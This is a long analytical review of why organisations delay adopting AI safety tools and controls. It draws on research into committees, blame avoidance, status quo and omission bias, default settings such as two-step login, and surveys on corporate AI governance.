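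Uncertainty can also lead people to approve a bad change, as another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples shows. Once a company adopts a bad tool, everyone finds out how it affects them and a second vote can remove it, but after a rejection nobody learns anything, so the same people vote the same way next year. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed the opening of trade but became its firmest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it.

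Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, replied that uncertainty can also help a reform pass and last. If most people would lose a little and a few would gain a lot, the eventual losers may vote for it in the hope of being among the few. People also adapt once a reform is in place. Departments that have rebuilt their work around the monitoring tool would vote to keep it, including some that would have voted against it if they had known from the start how it would affect them. His argument weakens the claim of a general bias against change, but he accepts that a rejected change stays rejected because no new information appears.

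The argument applies to a company only to the extent that votes decide the matter, because Fernandez and Rodrik assume that no mechanism gives more weight to people with more at stake. A chief executive who added up the hours would buy the tool despite the objections of six departments. A committee could get the same result by running the tool in all ten departments for a quarter and then voting, but the departments would have to think the tool might be kept. In the two-period version of the model, people who expect a reform to be reversed may refuse it because they would not recover the cost of adapting.

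### Blame

A manager who knows how a tool would help the company may still hesitate because she could be blamed if something goes wrong. Political scientists have studied blame avoidance mainly in governments. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He named several strategies that result. In a company, "agenda limitation" would mean never asking for the tool, "passing the buck" would mean referring the decision to another committee, and "jumping on the bandwagon" would mean buying whatever everyone else buys.

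Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) quote the political scientist Christopher Hood, who divides the people involved into those who blame ("blame makers") and those who are blamed ("blame takers"). Hinterleitner and Sager also distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of events and avoiding it in reaction to them. Delay over a safety measure is anticipatory. Before any incident, the manager considers what the board, customers and newspapers would say about each of her options if one happened.

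People tend to assign blame for failure more readily than credit for success. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. Credit is even harder to get for a safety tool that works than for a good result, because the tool's effect is that an incident doesn't happen.

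Organisational psychologists call the outcome a defensive decision. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) defines it as choosing an option that is second-best for the organisation in order to protect oneself if something goes wrong. Managers report often making such decisions, which differ from ordinary caution and can raise the organisation's risk. The paper cites financial analysts who understood before the 2008 crisis that their securities were toxic but held on to them, as everyone else did, because they could have been blamed for selling if the bubble had not burst.

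In an invented example, a manager is deciding which tool, if any, to buy to protect a chatbot. The yearly chance of an incident is 10% with no tool, 8% with the market leader's tool and 5% with a new tool from a little-known vendor. An incident would cost the company $2 million. If one happened, her superiors would blame her mildly for buying what everyone buys, slightly more for doing nothing, and severely for trusting an unknown vendor.

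| Choice | Chance of an incident | Blame if it happens | Expected blame | Expected damage to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 5% | 10 units | 0.50 | $100,000 |
| Market leader | 8% | 3 units | 0.24 | $160,000 |
| No tool | 10% | 4 units | 0.40 | $200,000 |

The manager minimises her expected blame by buying the market leader's tool. If the two tools cost the same, this choice costs the company $60,000 a year more in expected damage than the new tool. If blame for inaction falls from 4 units to 2, having no tool becomes her best choice, with an expected blame of 0.20. Her superiors could cause this unintentionally, for example by accepting "nobody else had it either" as an excuse. The new tool becomes her best choice only if the blame attached to it falls below 4.8 units, or if blame for the other two choices rises a lot.

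The example also shows why deferring can suit the manager better than refusing outright. Suppose she sends the purchase to a committee while the chatbot keeps running, with a 10% yearly chance of an incident. If one happens, she can point to the review, so her blame is only 1 unit. Her expected blame is then 0.10 a year, the lowest of all her options. The excuse weakens with time, however. If the blame grows by 1 unit for each further quarter of review, the yearly rate is 0.20 in the second quarter and 0.30 in the third, so she waits two quarters and then buys the market leader's tool. Under a rule that treats any review longer than three months as a decision to do nothing, she would buy it after one quarter. Deferral would also be less attractive if the chatbot had to stay off during the review, because she would have to answer for the lost business.

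Whether a committee changes a purchasing decision depends on how it divides the blame. If five members split the blame for every option equally, each member's expected blame falls to a fifth, but the ranking of the options stays the same, so the committee buys the market leader's tool, as a manager deciding alone would have done. Joint approval helps a new tool only if it removes more blame from an unfamiliar choice than from a familiar one. This might happen if superiors came to see the purchase as the company's decision rather than one manager's gamble. Members can also use the group to hide their individual positions. Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite research on the European Council, whose members sometimes decide by consensus because a formal vote would reveal who had opposed the majority.

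Handing a decision to a committee does not always slow it down. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argued that politics built on blaming opponents tends to end in stalemate. Brookings, the think tank behind the paper, published a list of remedies with it. The first is to pass the matter to an unelected body, often a temporary commission, which can reach a deal behind closed doors. Unlike a temporary commission, a standing AI committee that can always ask for another review may have no specific task or end date.

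Managers may also overestimate how well evading blame protects them. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought them better leaders. But voters judging a mayor or governor are very different from a board judging a purchasing manager, and accepting blame after a crisis is different from risking it beforehand. Marx-Fleck and colleagues put more weight on the manager's working environment. They expect fewer defensive decisions where staff believe they can take a personal risk without being punished for a mistake, and more where staff fear for their jobs.

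### When the scrutiny is worth the wait

Committees also catch bad purchases and stop unsafe deployments. Suppose each of the six approvers still holds back a good tool 10% of the time, but holds back a useless one 40% of the time. A single approver would let 60% of useless tools through at the first meeting, while six together would let through fewer than 5%. If the vendor keeps trying, a useless tool needs more than 20 quarterly meetings on average to get through, and most vendors would give up well before then. Each extra approver stops fewer useless tools than the one before. At a given meeting, the sixth stops about 3 more useless tools in every 100 and holds up about 6 more good ones in every 100. If both errors are equally harmful, adding the sixth approver makes sense only when useless proposals outnumber good ones by at least about two to one.

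A new AI system stays off while the approvers deliberate, so the six approvals act as a safety measure for launches. An organisation that abolished its committee to buy filters faster might also speed up the release of the chatbots that need them. It could instead keep all six approvals for launches and let one or two people approve protective tools.

Models of committees give some reason to think that members use the time well. In *Committees as Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) extend the reputation model to members who care how competent their colleagues think they are. These members prepare more thoroughly, especially in larger committees, where there are more colleagues to compare them with. But members have less reason to prepare when they expect the others to be unprepared. When one answer seems much more likely beforehand, members may also give that answer and keep contrary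 findings to themselves.

Requiring members to justify their votes can protect a committee against pressure from vendors. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models an interested party that bribes members to approve its project. The bribes have to be larger if members who vote yes must also do something burdensome, such as writing an expert report. The same rule makes approving a project more work than rejecting it. That is useful when a committee decides on risky launches, but it would add to the delay when the committee decides whether to adopt safety tools.

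A committee's minutes can help show whether it was scrutinising a proposal or protecting itself, which the length of the delay does not show. If it was scrutinising the proposal, a second hearing should follow a new test, a changed contract or a better answer from the vendor, and the tools it rejected should do worse in independent tests than those it approved. If members were protecting themselves, proposals would come back unchanged, and an unknown vendor's tool would wait longer than the market leader's even with equally good test results. Another clue is whether the committee restricted the unprotected system in the meantime, because members worried only about being blamed for what they signed would have no reason to do so.

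An organisation could get stronger evidence by experiment. It could randomly send proposals to two approvers or all six, then compare the useless purchases and incidents in each group a year later. To isolate the effect of blame, it could promise randomly chosen managers that nobody would hold a failed tool against them if they had tested it first. If those managers bought sooner and their tools worked just as well, fear of blame had been causing at least part of the delay. If they bought sooner but their tools worked worse, the fear had also been helping to screen out bad tools.

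## Experiments with people and with firms

The models of committees and blame assume that people would rather do nothing than make a visible mistake. Psychologists have tested assumptions of this kind for decades, usually by giving students short written problems. Economists have also offered firms useful technology and recorded which ones adopted it. These experiments involved choices about CD players, vaccines and ways to cut artificial leather, so the results apply to AI safety measures only where the circumstances are similar.

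### Choosing between two good options

A committee may agree that it needs a safety tool and still buy nothing because it cannot choose between two of them. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue in *Reason-based choice* that people look for a reason that would justify a decision to themselves or others. When two good options have different strengths, people have no clear reason to choose either, so they wait. Tversky and Shafir had tested this idea in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked students to imagine a one-day sale of CD players and say whether they would buy one or wait until they knew more.

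| What the shop offered | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Sony for $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a much better Aiwa for $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and a worse Aiwa for $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

More students waited when a second bargain was offered beside the Sony than when the Sony was the only player on offer. Yet adding a second bargain should not make anyone who would have bought the Sony prefer to wait.

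A version with real goods gave a similar result. Tversky and Shafir paid 80 students $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and let them swap the money for a pen worth more. When offered one kind of pen, 75% of the students swapped, but only 47% did when offered a choice of two kinds. In another experiment, students could choose one of two bets or pay $1 to see a further one. Averaged over the bets and a similar problem about student flats, they asked for another option 64% of the time when each of the first two was better in some way, and 40% of the time when one was plainly better.

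Later evidence weakens the finding considerably. In 2023 researchers published 40 replications, some exact and some with variations, and found no robust link between hard trade-offs and putting off a decision. The replications had 26,703 participants in all, while the groups in the CD-player and pen experiments had only about 40 to 125 students each. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the insurer's committee is slow because it has two good vendors, or that showing it a third, inferior product would speed it up.

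*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit. Difficult trade-offs did not explain this, and the effect disappeared only when one option was clearly the best. People seem to treat importance itself as a reason to take longer. If that holds in companies, a safety team that calls its proposal critical could get a slower answer, unless it also shows that the proposal is clearly better than the alternatives.

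Tversky and Shafir also found that people wait for information that will not change their decision. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. When the result was due in two days, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment and got the same pattern, although they could not reproduce a related finding about gambles.

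The insurer could make the same mistake with its chatbot by waiting for an audit of the chatbot's answers before it buys the monitoring tool. If the audit found many errors, the insurer would buy the tool to catch them, and if it found few, the insurer would buy the tool to keep errors rare. The audit would change only the reason given in the purchase memo. A company can check for this by writing down, before it commissions a test, what it would do after each possible result.

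### Keeping what is already in place

People also favour an option because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in their first year of an MBA, a questionnaire about business and policy decisions. One question asked them to divide a fixed budget between research on safer cars and research on safer motorways. When the question gave no current division, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on motorways. When it gave that as the current division, 52% chose it. When it gave a different division as the current one, 16% did.

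Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a simple rule to all their questions. If a share N of people would choose an option when nothing is in place yet, then

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

Suppose 60% of an organisation's managers would choose to monitor a chatbot if they were starting from nothing. If the chatbot already runs without monitoring, the rule predicts that 50% will vote to add it. If it already runs with monitoring, 67% will vote to keep it. With more options, the status quo's advantage grows in proportion. If managers like three tools and "no tool" equally well, and they currently have no tool, "no tool" gets 38% of the votes and each tool gets 21%. "No tool" therefore wins a simple count, although 62% of the managers voted to buy one.

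The students answered hypothetical questions in class, unpaid and in a hurry. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that real decisions should show a stronger bias, because managers have often defended the current arrangement in public and companies press them to leave things alone. The questionnaire also told the students that they had a decision to make, which people may not notice in ordinary working life.

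Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of Americans, of 311 and 316 people. They estimated that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. The bias still appeared in three of the four questions, most strongly in the one about the safety budget, but it mostly did not appear when people chose the colour of a new car.

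On the failure with the car, Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour takes one word to the dealer, and the buyer knows exactly what will result. A person changing jobs or investments can imagine costs and surprises that the question does not mention, so part of what looks like bias may be a sensible guess that change is troublesome. A company that adds an AI safeguard does face trouble, because someone has to connect the tool, train staff and deal with false alarms. An observer who sees only that a company has kept its old arrangement cannot tell how much of the delay is bias.

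Field evidence is ambiguous in the same way, though the effects are large. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied actual enrolments and found that Harvard employees tended to stay with the health plan they had first chosen when a more attractive one became available. Xiao and colleagues describe a survey of about 1,500 American electricity customers in which around 60% of households preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, whether or not their service was reliable.

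Status quo bias favours keeping an existing safeguard as much as it favours continuing without one. This is a reason to install monitoring when a system is launched, because a team that adds it a year later has to argue against the existing arrangement. It also means that a team proposing to replace an old safeguard with a better one will meet resistance unrelated to the merits of the change.

### Harm caused by acting and harm caused by doing nothing

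Safety measures can themselves cause harm. A filter that blocks instructions for suicide may also block someone asking for help. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a similar trade-off in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. People then said how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would accept and still vaccinate their own child. Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any number below 10. Most people named a lower limit, which averaged about 5.

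People were even more reluctant when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine's deaths all fell within a particular risk group, although no test could show whether a child belonged to it and the overall chance of death was the same. In AI, a manager might similarly hesitate over a filter after learning that its errors fall mainly on one kind of customer, even though nobody can identify those customers in advance and the total harm has not changed. That hesitation may be reasonable where fairness between groups is at stake, but it is harder to defend when nobody could act on the information.

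Psychologists call the preference for harm by inaction over harm by action "omission bias", and they disagree about how common it is. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb criticised how researchers had asked the questions and found little sign of a general bias in their own experiments. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error and some signs that researchers had left null results unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged or blamed others than when they made decisions themselves.

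If so, the problem in an organisation may lie more with the people who assign blame than with the manager who chooses. In the invented example of the chatbot tools, the manager's superiors blamed her more for a failed tool from an unknown vendor than for having no tool. She was responding to their preference for inaction and had none of her own. Training her to recognise omission bias would then change little, but a written promise from her superiors to judge both failures alike might change her decision.

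A survey of 316 American county emergency managers, who plan for floods and other disasters, suggests that the bias can also favour preparing. The managers answered questions about imaginary floods. About 70% of those asked said they would dislike failing to prepare for a flood that came more than preparing for one that did not, while 17% said the opposite. Among those told to imagine that they had failed to prepare, nearly 27% were extremely worried about keeping their jobs, compared with 3% of those told to imagine that they had prepared for a flood that never came.

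The comparison was uneven because a flood does more damage than a false alarm, whereas both mistakes killed children in Ritov and Baron's problem. The emergency managers may simply have minded the larger harm more. But many AI safety decisions are uneven in the same way, since an unnecessary filter wastes some money and a missing one can lead to a serious incident. Emergency managers differ from the insurer's purchasing staff because everyone knows whose job it was to prepare. An organisation that makes a named person responsible for AI incidents, as well as for the AI budget, gives that person a reason to fear doing nothing.

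In the same survey, managers considered a flood threatening 100 houses. Some chose between a plan that would certainly lose 75 houses and a gamble with a 75% chance of losing all 100 and a 25% chance of losing none. Of these, 89% gambled. Others read the same plan described as saving 25 houses for certain, and only 42% gambled. Students and members of the public had long shown this pattern, and the managers showed it too, despite years of working with uncertain forecasts.

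The managers' answers also depended on how a probability was written. When a forecast gave the chance of a destructive flood as "1 out of every 10", 68% said they were likely to activate a costly emergency plan, compared with 43% when it gave the chance as 0.1. A safety team might likewise get a different response if it described a 0.8% monthly risk of an incident as one expected incident in every 125 months of operation. Fewer than a fifth of the managers invited to take part replied, so those who did may not be typical.

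### Having to justify a decision

Organisations often try to improve decisions by making people answer for them. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves thinking only under narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will need to explain themselves. They must not know what their audience wants to hear, and must believe that it is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and judges how they reached the decision rather than its outcome.

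People who must justify a decision tend to adopt their audience's views if they know them, and to defend what they have done if they learn of the audience only after deciding. The extra thought that accountability prompts can also do harm, because accountable people may give more weight to irrelevant information. An AI committee does not meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions if its chief executive has already announced a launch date, and neither does a board that questions managers only after an incident.

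Accountability can also strengthen people's preference for the status quo. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to judge a drug that would help many patients and injure some. People were less willing to let the drug onto the market than to leave it there if it was already on sale, and having to justify their decision widened the gap. It also made them more inclined to put off the decision or hand it to someone else. A company replacing human advisers with a chatbot, or adding a filter that will wrongly block some customers, faces a similar choice, since the change would create new victims even if it reduced the total number.

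People who expect to justify a choice look for one that is easy to defend, and Shafir and colleagues suggest that a middle option often is. In one of the experiments they describe, 106 people divided evenly between two cameras costing $170 and $240. When another group of 115 people could also choose one costing $470, 57% took the $240 camera. Similarly, a committee choosing between no filter, a filter on the website chatbot and a filter on every chatbot may pick the website filter because it is the easiest to defend. Partial adoption would then result from which options were on the list, and a proposer who wants full coverage might do better to leave the website-only option off it.

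Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues ran the experiment closest to managers' decisions about safety measures in *Coping with uncertainty* (2025). They gave 315 managers in a large organisation scenarios based on real working life, in which one option served the organisation and another protected the manager. Tran, Nandula and colleagues report in *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, a digest of the study from the University of California, Riverside, that the employer was a German public administration and that the managers rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to make the choice described.

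Artinger and colleagues expected both psychological safety and honest, consistent leaders to reduce defensive decisions. Staff have psychological safety when they can take a risk without being punished for a mistake. Neither factor made a significant difference by itself, and defensive decisions became more common only when both were missing. Tran and colleagues report that about 18% of managers made the most defensive choices in that case, compared with 12% when staff lacked psychological safety but had an honest leader. An honest leader made no further difference where staff already felt safe.

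The gap of six percentage points is modest, and it came from written scenarios. Still, it modifies the earlier survey by Marx-Fleck and colleagues, which linked defensive decisions to low psychological safety. The experiment suggests that one trustworthy superior may be enough to reduce such decisions. For an AI safety measure, this could be an executive who promises in advance not to hold it against someone if the well-tested tool they chose fails, and who keeps that promise.

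Artinger and colleagues also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. The managers said that about 20% of their own most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, but they put the share among their colleagues at about 34%. They valued a defensive decision at roughly 70% of the best available one. Multiplying the 30% loss by their own share gives 6%, while multiplying it by their colleagues' share gives about 10%. Both figures rely on managers' impressions of decisions that they could not rerun, and both assume that the value of important decisions adds up to the organisation's revenue.

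### Firms that passed up savings

Experiments with firms can show whether organisations neglect measures that would pay for themselves, and why. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), by David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues, reports an experiment with football manufacturers in the Pakistani city of Sialkot. Workers there use a metal die to stamp pentagons and hexagons out of sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that wasted less material by fitting more pentagons onto each sheet, and they gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. Nearly every firm stood to gain from the new die, but after 15 months only five of the 35 had put it to use.

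The researchers suspected that the reason was how firms paid their workers. Most paid their cutters a fixed rate per piece. A cutter gained nothing from the leather he saved, and the new die slowed him down at first, which lowered his earnings. Owners also asked their cutters whether the die was any good, and some workers told them that it did not work well.

Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the die. In a randomly chosen half, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay for showing the owner that they had mastered the new method. The payment was trivial compared with the firm's possible gains, but it significantly raised the number of firms that used the die. It compensated the workers for the time they lost in learning and gave the owner an honest demonstration of what the die saved.

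The Sialkot experiment did not test AI safeguards, but something similar could happen with them. Suppose the insurer rewards its customer-service team for the number of conversations it closes, and the monitoring tool sends doubtful answers to a person for checking, which delays the team but benefits the insurer. When the head of the business asks how the trial is going, the team reports that the tool is slow and raises too many false alarms. This may be true, but nobody without an interest in the answer has checked. A small bonus for a fair trial, measured on known wrong answers in front of the budget holder, might cost less than another quarter of meetings. At a developer, the team that knows best how long a safeguard would take to build is often the one that would miss its release date.

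Such a payment would probably achieve less in AI, for two reasons. A football manufacturer sees the saved leather on the same day, while a filter's benefit is the incidents it prevents, so the demonstration has to use artificial test cases. The Sialkot firms were also mostly small, with an owner who could decide immediately. In a company with six approvers, persuading the people who use a tool removes only one obstacle.

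Soren Anderson and Richard Newell studied American factories that had received free energy audits from a government programme (*Information Programs for Technology Adoption*, 2004). The auditors listed projects that would save energy, with the cost and yearly saving of each. The factories adopted about half of them. They were more likely to adopt projects that were cheap and paid back quickly, which suggests that they read the advice and compared the costs with the savings.

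However, Anderson and Newell calculated that the factories typically wanted a return of 50% to 100% a year, so a project had to pay for itself within one or two years. Smaller companies say they use similar rules. By this standard, a safety measure that costs $200,000 to install and prevents an expected $90,000 of damage a year fails because it returns only 45%, even though it would save an expected $450,000 over five years. The factories were also 40% more responsive to the initial cost than to the yearly saving, so a subsidy that cuts the price by 10% should do about as much as a 14% increase in savings. A high required return can be rational for a firm that is short of cash or doubts the auditor's estimates. Anderson and Newell's data cannot separate these reasons from impatience.

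Suresh Muthulingam, Charles Corbett and colleagues (2013) studied more than 100,000 recommendations made to over 13,000 firms by the same audit programme. *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms* reports that the average project would pay for itself in just over a year, yet firms left many undone. Firms were more likely to adopt a recommendation that appeared early in the auditor's list. The number of recommendations made no difference to adoption, which is further reason to doubt that having many good options paralyses managers.

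An outside assessor of AI systems could apply these results by putting the most important safeguard first in its report and stating what it costs to install. A developer would probably carry out a smaller share of the recommendations than the half that factories adopted, because the factories had volunteered for a free audit and kept the savings. Much of the benefit of an AI safeguard may go to outsiders, as in the spillover example, and it is far harder to estimate than an electricity bill.

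### Default settings

A vendor can switch a safeguard on by default and let customers turn it off, rather than wait for organisations to choose it. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), by Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan and colleagues, combines experiments on defaults. Across 58 data sets with 73,675 participants, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. An effect of this size would raise uptake from 50% to about 75%.

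The effect of defaults varied a great deal between studies. It was larger in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they owned the default option and would lose something by changing. A software vendor that turns on a filter by default can benefit from both tendencies, since customers may assume that the vendor knows best and may feel that switching the filter off means giving up protection. Customers who distrust the vendor have less reason to take the default as a recommendation.

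Published averages can exaggerate such effects because journals prefer positive results. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, by Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues (2022), reanalysed a large collection of studies on defaults, reminders and other light forms of persuasion. After correcting for this bias, it found little evidence that such methods work on average. Its conclusion was less certain for methods that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. The experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled are therefore better evidence that defaults can have large effects than that they have large effects on average.

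Large natural experiments make the effects of defaults hard to dismiss altogether. Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison of car insurance in two American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had the full right to sue by default but could give it up for a cheaper policy, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right by default but could pay more for the full one, and 20% did. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 49% among those hired shortly before the change.

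The pension study also shows a drawback of defaults. Many new employees kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund that the company had picked for them, including some who would probably have chosen to save more. Similarly, if an AI vendor ships a product with a weak filter switched on by default, customers who would otherwise have looked for a strong one may assume they have dealt with the problem.

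The most relevant evidence comes from account security. Two-step login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Few people used it while it was optional. Grzegorz Milka, a Google engineer, said in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts had it. Microsoft reported that in December 2021 only 22% of the business customers of its login service used strong authentication, although it was available and well known. These customers were organisations with IT departments, so the neglect was not limited to private users unaware of the risk.

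In 2021 Google began switching on two-step login for users who had not asked for it. It reported in February 2022 that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had halved. Microsoft had introduced a package called security defaults in October 2019, which turned on two-step login and several other protections for new business customers. Alex Weinert, Microsoft's head of identity security, reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* (2022) that organisations using the package suffered 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers as a whole. Most of these organisations left it switched on. Microsoft then began extending the package to older customers and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts.

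Neither company ran a randomised trial or published its methods in enough detail for outsiders to check. Google started with accounts that already had a recovery phone number or email address, whose owners could switch easily and may already have been more careful. Microsoft compared mostly newer organisations with a population that included older ones, which often run outdated software that attackers can exploit. Some of the 80% probably reflects differences between the customers. Even so, a default that reached hundreds of millions of accounts, and that most customers kept, changed more behaviour than years of advice had.

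Two-step login had advantages that many AI safeguards lack. Its benefit was already well established. Lucas Meyer, Sergio Romero and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023) that it lowers the risk of compromise by about 99%. It takes the user a few seconds, and a provider can quickly see whether it works by counting stolen accounts. Content filters against ordinary misuse are the closest AI equivalent, since they have a good record and the vendor can build them into the product. But customers have a daily reason to turn off a default setting that makes a chatbot noticeably slower or refuses reasonable questions.

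Vendor defaults also don't affect a developer's internal decisions, such as whether to delay a release for further tests, because no vendor configures them. The developer has to set those defaults itself. OpenAI's rule about pausing suspicious activity works on the same principle, and the people who wrote it can change it.

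## Surveys and interviews of managers

Experiments use choices set up by the researcher, so they don't show how often managers protect themselves at work or how many companies run AI without controls. To estimate that, researchers and consultancies have mostly asked managers and companies directly. The answers give rough frequencies, but they depend on who replies, how the question is worded and what people will admit.

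### How often managers protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for *C. Y. A.* (office slang for covering oneself). After telling the managers that people in organisations frequently make defensive decisions, they asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5, with 80% of managers reporting at least one and 17% at least five. Defensive decisions were common at all six levels of the hierarchy.

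The administration's training academy emailed the heads of section, who were supposed to forward the invitation down through each level of management. The researchers estimated that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it, so the 950 who replied were between 35% and 63% of recipients. They were less than 5% of the organisation's roughly 20,000 managers. A superior who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to forward the email. For this reason, and because people tend to under-report their own faults, the researchers consider 2.5 a conservative figure.

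Other biases could have pushed the figure up. Managers who resent a blaming workplace may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. The question also included a statement that defensive decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit. A "defensive component" could even include a consultant's report that a manager commissioned as protection against blame after choosing the best option. Nobody knows which biases are larger, but a quarter is at least close to the share that managers gave for themselves in Artinger's later experiment.

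The survey also asked how each manager's team treated failure, for example whether it responded to an error by first looking for the person responsible. Managers in teams that looked for causes and remedies reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was −0.31, so a team's attitude accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how many such decisions managers reported. Managers who spoke up more to their own superiors also reported fewer, but the link was weaker (−0.15). All the factors measured, including age and job satisfaction, together explained only 13% of the variation. Each manager answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so someone fed up with the job may have given gloomy answers to both.

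Some managers described defensive decisions. One kept on a senior colleague to avoid a conflict, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another kept a poor outside IT provider because finding a better one took effort. A third wrote that staff shortages left too little time to examine the facts, so managers put decisions off or made them defensively. These cases resemble the insurer's purchase of a monitoring tool in some ways, but the survey had no questions about AI or delay.

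Hajnal (*Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, 2005) thought it useless to ask Hungarian civil servants directly about their own failures. In his survey of 567 civil servants in 47 government organisations, he instead asked managers how often they consulted a superior about decisions they had the legal right to make alone. The question sounds harmless, so people have less reason to lie, although their answers also include sensible requests for advice. Managers referred a great many decisions to their superiors. Centralising decisions in this way was associated with worse performance in ministries, where the work was complex and changeable, but with better performance in regional offices with routine tasks.

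Hajnal also describes a project whose director would not choose even between two minor variants of one component. The director referred everything to the head of the agency, who was rarely available. The plan was due after one month but took five, and the time left to carry it out shrank from ten months to five. A company could adapt Hajnal's question for its AI committee by asking members how many of the last ten proposals they received were ones they passed to someone else despite having the authority to decide.

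### Companies that run AI without controls

Surveys about AI controls are more recent and mostly commercial. In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked 681 such specialists in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* reports that 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour. The title overstates this result, because a respondent such as a privacy officer may not know what the operations team can do.

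EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives a more reassuring picture. In its survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 65% said they could immediately halt an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) or revoke its access. The two surveys asked different people about different systems, so their results do not contradict each other. Neither checked whether the answers were accurate. An insurer that wants to know how fast it can stop its chatbot would have to switch it off in a drill and time it.

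In August 2025 the British standards body BSI polled more than 850 business leaders in seven countries. According to BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), 24% said their organisation had an AI governance programme, meaning a set of rules and responsibilities for how it uses AI, rising to 34% among organisations with at least 250 staff. Compared with a BSI poll six months earlier, the share with formal processes to control AI use had risen from 15% to 47%, while the share that included AI risks in their wider compliance duties had fallen from 60% to 49%. The earlier poll also covered India and drew on a much broader group of workers, so these large swings in opposite directions probably owe more to who answered than to changes in companies.

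BSI's 24% is far below the 98% of companies that told the accounting and consulting firm EY they had a formal AI governance policy. EY (2026) said in September, when it announced the survey, that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. These companies are larger than most of BSI's, and a policy is easier to have than a programme. Of the EY respondents, 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, so they would be unable to enforce a rule against such agents.

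The most quoted result of the EY survey is that 47% of companies had bypassed their own governance process. Accounts of it differ slightly. Neely writes that they did so at some point to meet a deployment deadline, and seems to count only companies that were testing or using AI agents. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) refers to an urgent deployment, and Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, to deploying AI faster. Depending on which companies were counted, 47% is between 86 and 95 companies. A company that skipped a review once counts the same as one that skips them every month. Even with a perfectly random sample of 202, the true share could be about seven percentage points higher or lower.

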